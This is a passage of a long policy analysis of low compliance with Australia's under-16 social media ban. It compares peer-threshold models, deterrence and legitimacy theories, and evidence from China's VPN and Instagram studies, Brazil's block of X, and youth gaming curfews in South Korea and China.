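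The team asked a second question only of teenagers who had stopped using the platforms. They were to suppose that just a third of people their age had stopped and that the rest had carried on through workarounds. About 42% said they would eventually go back. The figure is 44% in the revised paper, according to the Max Planck Society, and was about half in the first draft. If 42% of the 27% who comply went back, about 16% would still be complying, which is close to the level the thresholds predict. But the question probably went to only a few dozen people, so the 42% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

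These teenagers' answers don't fit together very well. On average they said that 60% of their peers would have to stop before they would, but they believed that only 45% had. Under the model, many of them should not have been complying. But 58% also said they would stay off even if only a third of their peers did. An average threshold of 60% is then barely possible, and only if nearly all the others would need everyone to stop.

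One explanation is that people need more company to quit than to stay away once they have quit. Another is that some quit for reasons unrelated to their peers, such as a deleted account or a strict parent. Teenagers may also not know their own thresholds. Sunstein acknowledged in his Harvard Gazette interview that a self-report is "not as good as actual behavior", though he thinks there is good reason to believe it here.

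The wording probably raises the numbers. The team asked what it would take to stop using "social media", which many teenagers would take to include WhatsApp or Discord, so it is a bigger sacrifice than giving up the ten restricted platforms. A teenager who would drop Instagram if half her friends did might give a much higher number for social media as a whole.

The respondents came from Youth Insight, the same online student panel as in the main survey, and teenagers who sign up for surveys may differ from those who don't. The team cites three other surveys as independent support for its compliance estimate, but Youth Insight also worked on one of them, the Molly Rose Foundation's. At about the same time, Barnes and colleagues found a rate of use above 85%. If nearly all under-16s would have been users without the law, as in America, that rate implies compliance of only around 13%. Compliance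 in the spring would then already have been close to the predicted 15%, with little further decline to come.

### Whether Australia has a tipping point

The thresholds reported in the April paper don't produce a tipping point, despite the "tipping points" in its title. On the team's graph, *F*(*x*) is above *x* until compliance reaches about 15% and below *x* from there on, so compliance would drift down to about 15% from any higher starting point, including 70% or 80%. The table of thresholds gives the same result. The median is 80%, so only about half of teenagers would be content to stay off if 80% of their peers did. The formal model in the appendix also has a single resting level, because the team assumes that *F* never rises steeply enough to create a second one.

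Sunstein instead treats the average threshold as the tipping point. He has written that the tipping point will be reached if about 70% of 14- and 15-year-olds stay off the platforms, and he told Harvard Gazette that getting somewhere above 70% off could bring the number of users "way, way down". In the group of ten teenagers above, 70% was enough because six of them had exactly that threshold. Real thresholds are more spread out, and many teenagers say they would need nearly everyone else to leave first.

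The team also tested for a tipping point more directly, by asking current users in the survey whether they would stop if 66% of their peers had. The April paper doesn't report the answers, but a large majority saying yes would have been better evidence than the average threshold is.

If the measured thresholds are accurate, the ban cannot become self-sustaining, and the government would have to enforce it indefinitely. That would not make it a failure. Speed limits also need permanent enforcement, and few people would expect drivers to obey them just because 70% of drivers already did. But the quality of the ban's age checks would matter more, because peers would work against the law for as long as it lasted.

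Peers probably also matter more on some platforms than on others. The team counts a teenager as a user if she used any of the ten platforms in the past week, including YouTube, which many children watch alone and without an account. The theory fits Snapchat much better, because people use it mainly to talk to friends. Yet in the eSafety Commissioner's survey, Snapchat was the only platform where use fell by a statistically significant amount. If friends were the main reason teenagers stayed, Snapchat should have been among the hardest platforms to leave. The need for an account may explain the difference, and the fall was under four percentage points, but the result still fits poorly with a theory based on friends.

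### Popular teenagers and their influence

So far every teenager has counted equally, but a class may take more notice of some departures than others. Granovetter had already considered this, using the example of a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If everyone counted equally, he would stay out. But he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts friends double. To him, 63 out of 120 people seem to be rioting, or 52.5%, so he joins in.

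Bursztyn and colleagues do the same with popularity. They give each teenager a weight for social influence and assume that people respond to the weighted share of compliers. In the invented group of ten, let three popular teenagers count as 1.7 people each and the other seven as 0.7. Suppose seven of the ten comply. If they are the seven less popular teenagers, the weighted share is only 49%, and compliance unravels. If they are the three popular teenagers and four of the others, the weighted share is 79%, and everyone follows.

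To find out which case Australia resembles, the team asked whether teenagers who comply with the ban are more or less popular than those who don't. Some 44% said less popular, 5% said more popular, and 51% saw no difference. Among current users of the platforms, 49% said less popular. Users also reported an average of 438 Instagram followers, against 226 for non-users. The Max Planck Society's revised figures are similar, with 45% saying less popular, 4% saying more popular, and averages of 366 followers for users and 201 for non-users.

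The popularity answers are good evidence that complying doesn't earn a teenager any status, which is a problem for a law that relies on social pressure. They are weaker evidence that the most influential teenagers are the ones who stayed. About half of respondents thought complying made no difference to popularity, and Instagram users may well think less of people who have left. The follower counts reflect Instagram use more than popularity, since someone who has given up the app, or never used it, will have fewer followers there. Less popular teenagers may also have left more readily because they had less to lose, in which case the differences in popularity mostly predate the ban.

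If the status argument is right, a platform could close many accounts and barely affect a school's social life if the best-connected students kept theirs. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that it matters whether age checks reach "socially central users". A count of removed accounts, such as the millions that platforms reported in Australia, doesn't show whether the checks reached those users.

### The comparison with smoking

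Bursztyn and colleagues contrast Australia with the decline of smoking, in which quitting did gain status. They rely on work by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who followed 12,067 people in an American town from 1971 to 2003. The share who smoked fell from about half to about a tenth over that period, according to *Clustered marginalization of minorities during social transitions*, a later modelling study that uses the data. Connected groups quit together, and people of higher status tended to quit first. Those who kept smoking moved towards the edges of the social network and mixed increasingly with other smokers.

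*Efficacy of a smoking cessation program in a population of adolescent smokers*, a trial in vocational schools, found weak evidence of the same thing among teenagers. Among smokers who did not join the quitting programme, 25.4% quit in classes where at least two students joined, compared with 15.2% in classes where fewer did. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and classes with more volunteers may have been keener to quit anyway.

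A teenager who leaves Snapchat on her own loses touch with friends, while a smoker who quits alone does not, so the first departures from Snapchat are harder. But once enough of her friends leave, Snapchat becomes close to useless to her, whereas cigarettes still appeal to an addicted smoker when nobody else smokes. Social media use could therefore, in principle, collapse much faster than smoking did.

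The periods compared also differ in length, four months against three decades. Smoking declined while governments raised taxes and ran campaigns for years, and shops could refuse to sell cigarettes to children. Sunstein gives seat belts as another example of slow change. Buckling up once suggested that the driver was reckless or the passenger a coward, but now it suggests the passenger is doing the right thing.

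Bursztyn and colleagues consider whether compliance in Australia will improve with time. They reject the idea that teenagers have yet to notice how many of their peers have left, because teenagers' guesses about compliance were roughly correct. They can't rule out that attitudes will change over a longer period. A law can affect what people think is right, but teenagers can see that most of their classmates are still on the platforms and that nobody gets into trouble for it, which works against that effect. Children who reach their teens without ever having had an account may be less attached to the platforms and have lower thresholds for complying. How much that helps depends on whether they look to others their own age or to older teenagers, who are free to use the platforms.

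### The remedies they propose

The team's proposals are meant either to get more teenagers to comply or to lower the share of peers who must comply before each teenager will. The team has not tested any of these proposals in Australia.

One option is to restrict access by school grade. An age limit of 16 gives some students access months before their classmates. The 14-year-olds in the survey said that about one in ten of their classmates was 16 or over, and the 15-year-olds said nearly four in ten. Use of the platforms was also higher at 15 (68%) than at 14 (57%), which may reflect the influence of older classmates, though use may rise with age anyway. Platforms can't tell a student's grade from a selfie or a passport, but a government could approximate a grade limit by giving everyone in a school-year cohort access on the same date.

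The team also suggests limiting time on the platforms instead of banning accounts. A teenager with an hour a day can still see what her friends are planning, so she has less reason to evade the rule, and the limit reduces the heavy use that most worries parents. The team expects this to work best when a whole group of friends adopts the same limit. In its survey, 72% of under-16s said they would prefer an app that limits their use to the ban. This shows that they dislike the ban, but not that they would keep such an app switched on. Bursztyn and Duckworth's stake in a digital wellness company matters most for this finding, because an app that limits use is a digital wellness product. A mandatory time limit for under-16s would need age checks too.

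Campaigns could make staying off social media more respectable. As evidence that mass media can change norms, the team cites research on Brazilian soap operas, which affected how many children viewers had. Sunstein would like admired young people to say that they have quit and are happier. He also cites separate evidence that people who learn of an emerging norm tend to follow it. That tendency would be hard to use in Australia now, because teenagers already know fairly accurately how few of their peers comply, and a truthful campaign would have to tell them that the number is falling.

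Rewards would act on individuals directly. The April paper mentions cash for teenagers who can show they have stayed off, vouchers for other activities and tax credits for parents. Sunstein suggests free concert tickets, which might have more symbolic than economic value. Someone would have to verify that the teenagers had stayed off, which is harder than verifying their age because a child can show a phone without the app and still use an account on a friend's phone.

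The last of the April proposals is to give teenagers something else to do together, such as organised after-school activities, so that those who leave the platforms lose less contact with their friends. In the model, this lowers thresholds without changing the platforms or the law.

Two members of the team, Christopher Roth and Filip Milojević, later drew up recommendations for Germany with the economist Matthias Sutter. These repeat much of the April paper but add calls for reliable sign-up procedures without workarounds and regular audits of the platforms, which is close to what Australia's regulator wants. They think the ban has come too late for today's teenagers. If enforcement becomes consistent and credible, they expect the ban to do more for younger children, who may grow up without assuming that everyone has an account before 16.

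## How demand, penalties and acceptance of the rule affect compliance

The last of the three explanations for low compliance starts from how individuals differ in how much they want the technology, how much risk they see and whether they accept the rule. Two girls in the same class, with the same friends online, can respond differently to a TikTok ban because one is bored with the app and inclined to obey the law, while the other wants it badly, sees no risk and thinks the rule is silly.

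Roughly, a person evades when

*b* > *c* + *p* × *f* + *m*

Here *b* is what continued use is worth to her compared with the next best thing, *c* is the trouble of the workaround, *p* is the chance that someone catches her, *f* is the penalty if they do, and *m* is her discomfort at breaking a rule she thinks she should obey. For a 14-year-old in Australia, *f* is zero. If no platform has checked her age, *c* is also zero, and only *m* discourages her from keeping her account.

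### Deterrence and legitimacy

Economists have mostly concentrated on the expected penalty, *p* × *f* (the probability of being caught times the fine). Gary Becker gave the argument its modern form in 1968, when he treated an offence as a gamble that people take less often as the expected loss rises. A government can increase that loss by raising the fine or the odds of detection. Raising the fine is cheaper, but a $1,000 fine imposed on one offender in 10,000 has an expected cost of ten cents.

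The American psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that deterrence leaves much of people's obedience to the law unexplained. He interviewed about 1,600 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed roughly half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had a right to their obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how risky they thought breaking the law was. Tyler calls this belief legitimacy. It depended more on whether people thought the authorities had treated them fairly and listened to them than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

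Tyler also found that people obeyed more when they thought the prohibited act was wrong. This is separate from seeing the law as legitimate, since a teenager might agree that parliament is entitled to set an age limit for Instagram and still see no harm in using it.

The two theories differ most when nobody is watching, which is the usual situation online. Deterrence theory predicts widespread evasion, while Tyler's argument predicts that people who think the rule-maker is fair will mostly comply. His evidence is limited because it relies on self-reports, and someone who speeds every day may criticise the police to feel better about speeding. Most of the offences he studied had also been illegal for a long time, and people find it harder to comply with a new ban on something they did legally last month.

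### Free access for Beijing students

If demand matters as much as this view suggests, a weak check should be enough to keep people from something they don't much want. China's government blocks many foreign websites with a filter known as the Great Firewall, which people can get past with a VPN. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when the VPN is free.

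Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past the filter, and randomly divided the other 1,476. About two-thirds received a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Some of these students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months they got newsletters about blocked news sites. Over the next two they got four quizzes worth $2.50 each, with answers they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. These figures are from the 2018 draft of the paper.

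| | Free access only | Free access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 313 | 650 |
| Activated the tool | 55% | about 69% |
| Time on the New York Times after the encouragement ended | Almost none | About 3.4 minutes a week more |
| Renewed, or meant to renew, at their own expense | Nearly 21% | 23% |

Unread emails don't explain the low activation rate, because 86% of the students who were given a free account with a Chinese video service in the same way activated it within a week. Among students who received only access, 27% of those who activated the tool didn't use it actively. Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news, so free access led only about two in every hundred students to become regular readers.

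The finding that access changed little is about news, but the Chinese students did want other things from the open internet. Active users spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. This demand explains why a fifth of the students who had received no encouragement still meant to pay for the tool.

Fear explains little of the pattern. When the experiment began, no Chinese law explicitly regulated the use of VPNs. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading, but the quizzes did, and students terrified of the authorities would be unlikely to read the New York Times for $2.50. The students knew the tool logged their activity, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it at least once to visit pornographic sites. But the researchers had promised them anonymity and independence from the government, so the experiment is weaker evidence about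 people with no such promise.

After the quizzes stopped, the students kept reading for an extra 3.4 minutes a week, about a quarter of the roughly 13 minutes that paying American subscribers to the New York Times spent on its website. The encouraged students read more in weeks when the paper carried more stories that Chinese outlets had left out. They also trusted foreign outlets more, and the price they were willing to pay for uncensored access rose by about a third. Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that "we have to carefully think about the demand for information too".

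The compliance formula is hard to apply here because it isn't clear what these students would have done without the filter. If the filter had vanished overnight in 2015, few of them would have read foreign news, so by that comparison hardly any were complying. But if it had never existed, many would have grown up reading foreign news and would have missed it if it were then blocked. Among the encouraged students, a few months of exposure was enough to create some lasting demand. A long-standing block can therefore prevent a lot of use while leaving few people who want to evade it.

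Peers did little to spread the habit of reading foreign news. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew of a censored event was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question on it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small to inform the whole student population unless many more students are encouraged to read foreign news. News reading has a weaker network effect than Snapchat, so the experiment is better evidence about private demand than about products that friends use together.

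### The block on Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people in mainland China already used. To study how those people responded, the political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected about 419,000 location-tagged Instagram posts from the mainland, in work published in 2018. Because the block covered the whole mainland, anyone who posted from there afterwards must have had a way around it.

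In Hobbs and Roberts's sample, the number of people who posted on an average day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% kept posting. By the compliance formula, with use before the block as the baseline, compliance was about 47%. They estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram. The range is wide because they had to guess how many users tag their location, and users who do may not be typical.

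Some of those people already had VPNs, but most of the increase in evasion probably came from new users. One VPN app went from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China overnight. The Open Technology Fund points out that Instagram users could have downloaded a VPN at any time before the block, but did so only when they lost access to a site they were used to.

On the day of the block, the rate at which people in China opened Twitter accounts rose more than sixfold, although Twitter had been blocked there since 2009. The new users weren't dissidents. Nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport, and only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics. By their second day, though, they were mentioning it about as often as other Twitter users in China. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect: people learn to evade one block to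 keep something they like, and the same tool then gives them access to everything else that is blocked. The episode also shows that people will evade a block without objecting to the rule, just to keep seeing photos.

Use of Instagram still fell by nearly half, so the block did much of what the government wanted. Roberts told Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, that most internet users are impatient, so making something slightly harder to reach has a large effect on what they read. But she added that visible censorship can draw people towards the banned material. The government seems to have responded by making the workaround harder to use. VPN providers reported growing disruption from November 2014, and by January the filter had become noticeably harder to get past.

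### Losing a habit and never forming one

The Beijing students ignored a free tool to get around the firewall, while millions of Instagram users went looking for one, partly because the Instagram users already knew what they would lose. They had followers, old photos and ongoing conversations there, and they couldn't reach the same people on any Chinese app. The students had never read the New York Times, so they weren't aware of missing anything.

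Timing also matters, because people have to learn a workaround only once. Someone who is mildly interested in foreign news can put off learning one indefinitely, but a person whose app stopped working this morning has a reason to do it today. After that, evading the next block takes almost no effort. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, the product has no good substitute and users face little risk of punishment. They note that the government spent years slowing Google down before blocking it outright in 2014, which may have gradually weaned people off it.

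The two studies are hard to compare directly because photo-sharing and foreign news are very different products, and elite students in Beijing are not typical Chinese internet users. In Hobbs and Roberts's data, the people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments, which fits the peer explanation as well as it fits habit. The comparison within Chen and Yang's experiment is stronger evidence that exposure creates demand, because they randomly assigned the encouragement to otherwise similar students.

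Australia's age limit both takes away something a 15-year-old has used for years and delays the habit for an 11-year-old with no account. The Chinese evidence suggests that children who never start may be easier to keep off. But the Beijing students had little contact with the blocked news sites, whereas an Australian 11-year-old can watch YouTube without logging in and see her older brother using Instagram. If a few quizzes could create a lasting interest in foreign news, years of watching videos without an account could well create an interest in having one. Australian teenagers also had a year's notice, so the rule was less of a shock than the Instagram block, but compliance was lower. Platforms' failure to check ages could explain the lower compliance by itself.

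### Brazil's fine for VPN users

The two Chinese studies offer little evidence on penalties, because users there faced almost none. Brazil threatened users with a very large one. On 30 August 2024 a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered internet providers to block X after the company refused to remove accounts and name a legal representative in the country. The order set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for any person or company that used a VPN or similar means to stay on X (quoted in full in Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). The daily fine was about $8,900, more than the average Brazilian earned in a year (Fortune, 2024). Moraes also told app stores to remove VPN apps, but suspended that part of the order the same day.

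A panel of the court upheld the block and the fine. The Brazilian bar association objected that the court should not fine users without due process (JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court upholds nationwide suspension of X* (2024)). This kind of complaint matters in Tyler's theory because it concerns the fairness of the procedure, not whether X should be available.

There seems to be no report of the court collecting the fine from an individual user. X itself paid about $5.2 million in fines before the court lifted the block on 8 October. Some people evaded the ban openly, including the conservative congressman Marcel van Hattem, who announced on X that he was posting through a VPN.

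Under the deterrence formula, even a large fine can have a small expected cost if the chance of being fined is low. If a user thinks that the court will fine one VPN user in 10,000 on a given day, the expected cost that day is five reais, which an enthusiast might well pay. Users who post are more likely to be fined than those who only read, because posts are public. The fine may therefore have reduced posting more than reading, and researchers can observe only the posting.

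Comparing Brazil's block of X with the Instagram block is a poor test of whether fines deter evasion, even though both governments suddenly cut off a popular network and only Brazil threatened users with a fine. Brazilians had reason to expect a short block, since it would end once X obeyed the court, and it lasted 39 days. Waiting is easier than learning a workaround when a service may be back next week. Brazilians could also move to a rival, Bluesky, which gained more than a million Brazilian users in the first two days. So fewer people might have evaded Brazil's block than the Instagram block even without a fine.

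### Who kept posting in Brazil

*The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, by five political scientists including Roberts, examines whether politics decided which Brazilians stayed on the banned platform. The ban grew out of a long dispute between the court and supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, some of whom had stormed Congress and the court in January 2023. People could therefore show respect for the court by obeying the ban, or loyalty to Bolsonaro's side by evading it.

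The team estimated users' politics from the news sites they shared in about 14 million tweets from the three months before the ban. The scores closely matched survey-based measures (correlation 0.85). They also collected the full posting histories, from June to December 2024, of 7,471 people who had shared at least five different political news sites. These people were unusually engaged in politics, and the team did not choose them at random, so the results describe X's most partisan users better than its 40 million or so ordinary ones.

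To isolate the effect of the ban, the team compared each user's activity with their own activity in June and adjusted for daily swings that affected everyone. Posting fell sharply during the ban but not to zero. Relative to June, right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active as left-leaning ones. For example, if left-leaning users had dropped to a tenth of their June rate, right-leaning users would have been posting at almost six-tenths of theirs. Right-leaning users produced the great majority of posts, while most left-leaning users complied or at least fell silent.

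Both groups faced the same fine, so its size cannot explain the gap between them. Conservatives may have thought it less likely that the court would dare to collect it, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in how far the groups accepted the court's authority probably explain part of it.

The gap also reflects demand and peer effects among people who share a party, neither of which the study can fully separate from acceptance. Under Elon Musk, X had become more congenial to conservatives, who may have missed it more. As left-leaning users left, X became less useful to the left-leaning users who stayed, and the team treats this as a separate reason for leaving.

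Behaviour after the ban supports this caution. From 8 October everyone could use X legally, so left-leaning users could return without breaking any rule. Yet right-leaning users were still much more active three months later, and 9% of the whole sample never came back. That share probably understates the loss, because the team could not collect the histories of people who had deleted their accounts. If many left-leaning users preferred to stay away once X was legal again, some of their absence in September was also due to preference rather than obedience.

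A smaller problem is that the block failed for a time when X changed its network provider on 18 September. Brazilians could reach the site without a VPN until internet providers restored the block, so some posts from those days did not involve evasion.

Political disagreement doesn't always lead to evasion, either. *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the Brazil research, cites Yevgeniy Golovchenko's study of Ukraine's 2017 block on the Russian social network VKontakte. He found no partisan difference in compliance, although the block was highly political. Legitimacy might therefore matter only under certain conditions, such as when one side treats evasion as a public show of loyalty, but two countries are too few to tell.

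### What Australian teenagers expect to happen to them

Few Australian teenagers expect to be penalised for breaking the ban. In the spring survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 22% of the 14- and 15-year-olds thought there were personal consequences, and 47% thought only the platforms faced any. They knew the rule itself much better, and 86% could tell which platforms it covered. Three-quarters said getting round it was easy or very easy.

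So for most teenagers both *p* × *f* and *c* are close to zero, and deterrence theory predicts roughly the low compliance that surveys have found. But the peer explanation and the regulator's account of missing checks predict it too. Comparing the 22% who expected consequences with their classmates might help separate these explanations. If the 22% used the platforms much less, that would suggest fear of a penalty has some effect, although more cautious teenagers may be both more likely to expect trouble and more likely to stay off anyway. It's also unclear what "consequences" meant to them, since a 14-year-old could reasonably have been thinking of a deleted account or a row with her parents.

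There is also little evidence on whether teenagers accept the law. Roth told the Max Planck Society that those who quit did so because they expected others to, "not because they found the law convincing". He inferred this from the thresholds teenagers reported, which don't measure respect for parliament or its reasons. A teenager could think the law is fair and still not quit until most of her class had. To test Tyler's argument in Australia, researchers would have to ask teenagers whether they think the government has a right to set the limit and whether it listened to people their age, then check whether the answers predict use among teenagers with similar friends.

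### When adults help

Some Australian adults helped children break the law, although polls before it took effect found most Australians in favour of it. Tyler's theory might seem to predict better compliance from adults given that support. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 25% of the teenagers who kept using the platforms said a parent, an older sibling or another adult had helped them open a new account after a platform closed theirs. The revised figure is 22%, according to the Max Planck Society. In the April survey, 42% named a parent's or older sibling's account as a way round the ban.

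The 25% is hard to reconcile with the 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds in the same survey who had never lost an account. If about 64% of those still using the platforms had also never lost one, about seven in ten of the rest must have had an adult's help. That seems too high, especially as only 11% of the account holders in the regulator's survey said a parent had helped them get round a check. Some respondents may have counted help with an account they opened years earlier. An unknown part of the 25% was also help from older siblings, who may be only 18.

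Many parents can support the law even while many help children break it. Even if two in three parents back the law, the remaining third could include all of those who help. Some supporters probably help too. A parent may want every child in the class off Instagram but not want her own daughter to be the only one missing, so the network effect can influence parents as well as children.

Help from a parent weakens the restriction. The parent can supply the email address, face or identity document that the platform requires, so the child can get around the restriction with almost no effort. A child who might have felt uneasy about breaking the law also now has permission from the adult whose opinion probably matters most to her.

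## Gaming curfews in South Korea and China as a test of strict checks

China has one of the strictest age limits that any government has put on a digital product, but children can get around this one too when adults lend them their identity. Anyone who plays an online game there has to sign in under a real name, which game companies check against a national system, so a 14-year-old can't get past the check with a false birthdate. If Australian children stayed on social media mainly because platforms never properly checked their ages, gaming among Chinese minors should have fallen sharply once companies did check. South Korea tried a narrower rule a decade earlier, and researchers there could follow its effects for four years.

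### South Korea's midnight block

In November 2011 South Korea barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Researchers could study the law, often called the Cinderella law, because a large annual survey already asked Korean teenagers about their sleep and internet use.

Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, compared the 2011 and 2012 rounds of that survey. They found that the law lengthened sleep by 1.5 minutes and lowered the probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points, but raised the probability of heavy internet use by 1.6 points. These effects were statistically significant but tiny, and they differed between boys and girls. They called the law's effectiveness arguable.

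*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same survey up to 2015, with about 244,000 responses. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which here meant subtracting the change among unrestricted teenagers, those 16 and over, from the change in the restricted group over the same period. This is meant to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the spread of smartphones.

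| Year | Daily internet use of under-16s, relative to older teenagers and to 2011 | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.6 minutes less | No |
| 2013 | 3.2 minutes less | No |
| 2014 | 1.1 minutes less | Yes |
| 2015 | 2.2 minutes more | Yes |

They found no change in sleep or internet addiction. Using data from the same survey, one team found a slight increase in heavy internet use in the law's first year, and the other found a slight decrease in time online. An effect this small can change direction with the choice of measure.

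A small effect doesn't prove that children got round the block, because both teams measured all internet use and most children under 16 are asleep after midnight. If one in twenty had been playing for an hour after midnight each night and the law had stopped all of them, average use would have fallen by three minutes a day, about what Choi and colleagues found for 2012.

The way the effect faded is a bigger problem for the law. Children may have learned workarounds or moved to things the law didn't cover. The government blamed other media when it proposed repeal in August 2021, citing the growth of mobile games, online video, webtoons and social media. The Assembly voted for repeal that November. Critics pointed to workarounds, saying many children played through the night on overseas accounts or with a parent's identification, according to The Korea Times (2021). Neither survey study measured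 how many children used workarounds or switched to other media, so the Korean evidence can't show whether the identity checks failed or the law covered too little.

### China's two rules

China's government has restricted games for longer. It banned consoles in 2000, and players turned to online games, which were starting to boom, according to Fortune (2021). It began work on a real-name system for online games in 2005. Researchers have studied the limits that two later rules set for under-18s.

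| | From November 2019 | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 90 minutes a day | None |
| Friday to Sunday | 90 minutes a day | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Public holidays | 3 hours a day | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Most hours in an ordinary week | 10.5 | 3 |
| Identity checks | Each company checks its own players | All games connect to a national system |
| Play without registering | Under an hour, as a guest | None |

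The first rule also banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In some accounts, its three-hour limit covers weekends as well as public holidays, which would raise the weekly total to 13.5 hours.

The government announced the second rule on 30 August 2021, and it took effect two days later. Companies may not offer any service to users who do not register and log in with their real identities (Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021)). The regulator told China Daily that it still allowed one hour of play because some teachers and parents accept moderate gaming, and that the notice did not apply to offline games.

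As in Australia, the duty falls on companies, but Chinese game companies have much more to lose. The regulator can fine them or suspend their licences, and every new game needs government approval, which the authorities have repeatedly paused. Australia's regulator had not fined any platform by early December 2026.

### Seven billion hours of play

The largest study of these rules found no fall in gaming. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) uses play records from Unity Technologies, which makes software for building games. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in China during the 11 weeks before and 11 weeks after 1 November 2019. They include about 2.4 billion player profiles, far more than China's population, so many players must have had several. The games logged playtime automatically, so the study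 doesn't depend on players' memory or honesty.

The team counted a profile as a heavy player in a given week if it logged more than four hours a day on six days. On average, 0.77% of profiles met that standard before the rule and 0.88% after it. Average play per profile also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The team doesn't conclude that the rule backfired, because it had decided in advance to disregard anything smaller than a doubling of the odds of heavy play, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.14. Over the same weeks, heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden.

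A second analysis followed 10,000 profiles that had played in each of the 22 weeks, including some that seemed to leave China after the rule, as a VPN user's would. These players became less likely to play heavily over time, probably because people tire of a game, but the rule did not speed up this decline. At a reviewer's suggestion, the team also examined the stricter 2021 rule. The share of profiles playing heavily rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

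Unity's records don't include players' ages, and most Chinese players are adults. Fortune cites an estimate that 15% of Chinese players are under 18. Children also play less than adults on average. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in September 2020.

If Unity's games had a similar mix of minors and adults, and every minor had cut their play to almost nothing in November 2019, total play would have fallen by about 6%. Average play per profile rose by 7% that autumn and by 17% in 2021. Changes that large in adult play could have hidden even full compliance by minors.

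The team's threshold for a meaningful effect, which for a decrease means halving the odds of heavy play, is even harder to reach. Suppose minors were 15% of heavy players and all of them stopped playing heavily. The share of heavy profiles would drop only from 0.77% to about 0.65%. The rule could have passed this test only if about half of all heavy players were children. The definition of heavy play also excludes many children the rule was meant to affect. A 13-year-old who plays for three hours every day is at twice the legal limit but doesn't count as a heavy player.

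The sample also matters because Unity's records come mainly from small developers. Large companies such as Tencent, which have the staff to check identities and the most to fear from the government, said they were complying. Children may have moved from large companies' games to those of small developers that didn't check, which would increase play in Unity's records. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but urge caution about it.

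They acknowledge that they can't say what happened among young people specifically, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that the rules did not noticeably reduce heavy gaming in these games as a whole.

### What minors told a national survey

A study that had data on people's ages found a large effect. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) examined the 2021 rule using the China Family Panel Studies, a nationally representative survey held every two years. The main sample is 1,360 responses from high school students aged 16 to 19 in the 2020 and 2022 rounds. The rule covers those under 18 but not their older schoolmates, who serve as the comparison group for another difference-in-differences estimate. These are the average minutes spent online per day, on phones and computers combined.

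| | 2020 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 256 | 237 | −19 |
| 18 and over | 272 | 328 | +56 |

Minors spent about 20 minutes less online a day than they had two years before, while older students spent nearly an hour more, a difference of about 75 minutes. After adjusting for gender, type of household registration, parents' education and province, the working version of Wang's paper estimates the effect at 56 minutes a day, or about a fifth of average use. This estimate is right only if minors' use would also have risen steeply without the rule.

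Wang supports that assumption with earlier rounds of the survey, in which the internet use of minors and older students moved together. But the survey changed its internet questions in 2020 and had not asked about online games before then, so gaming trends can't be checked the same way. Both the 2020 and 2022 rounds took place during the pandemic, which may have affected final-year students differently from younger ones.

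The size of the estimated effect is another reason for caution. Wang calculates that a representative student who went from playing as the 2019 rule allowed to obeying the 2021 rule would have played about 48 minutes less a day. The estimated fall in internet use is larger, at 56 minutes, even though four in ten students played no online games to begin with. Some of that fall must come from something other than gaming, or from the jump in older students' use. The margin of error runs from about 22 to 90 minutes, so the true effect could be much smaller.

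Gaming itself changed less. Relative to older students, the share of minors who played any online games fell by 11 percentage points and the share who played every day fell by 8, though the second result is only weakly significant. Among minors, 23% played daily in 2020 and 19% in 2022. Minors cannot legally play online on Mondays, so the 19% who played daily in 2022 were apparently still breaking the rule a year after it began, except any who meant offline games.

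The compliance formula gives a rate of 17% for daily play (1 − 19/23) if 23% of minors would have kept playing daily. It gives about 31% if their daily play would have changed as the older students' did, which would have left about 27% playing daily. Neither rate is much better than Australia's in the spring of 2026, despite China's national identity system. The comparison is rough, because someone who went from three hours a day to ten minutes still counts as a daily player. Minors were also already under the 90-minute limit at the 2020 baseline.

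The working version describes the result as "high compliance". The published abstract changes this to "substantial but incomplete compliance", which fits the figures better.

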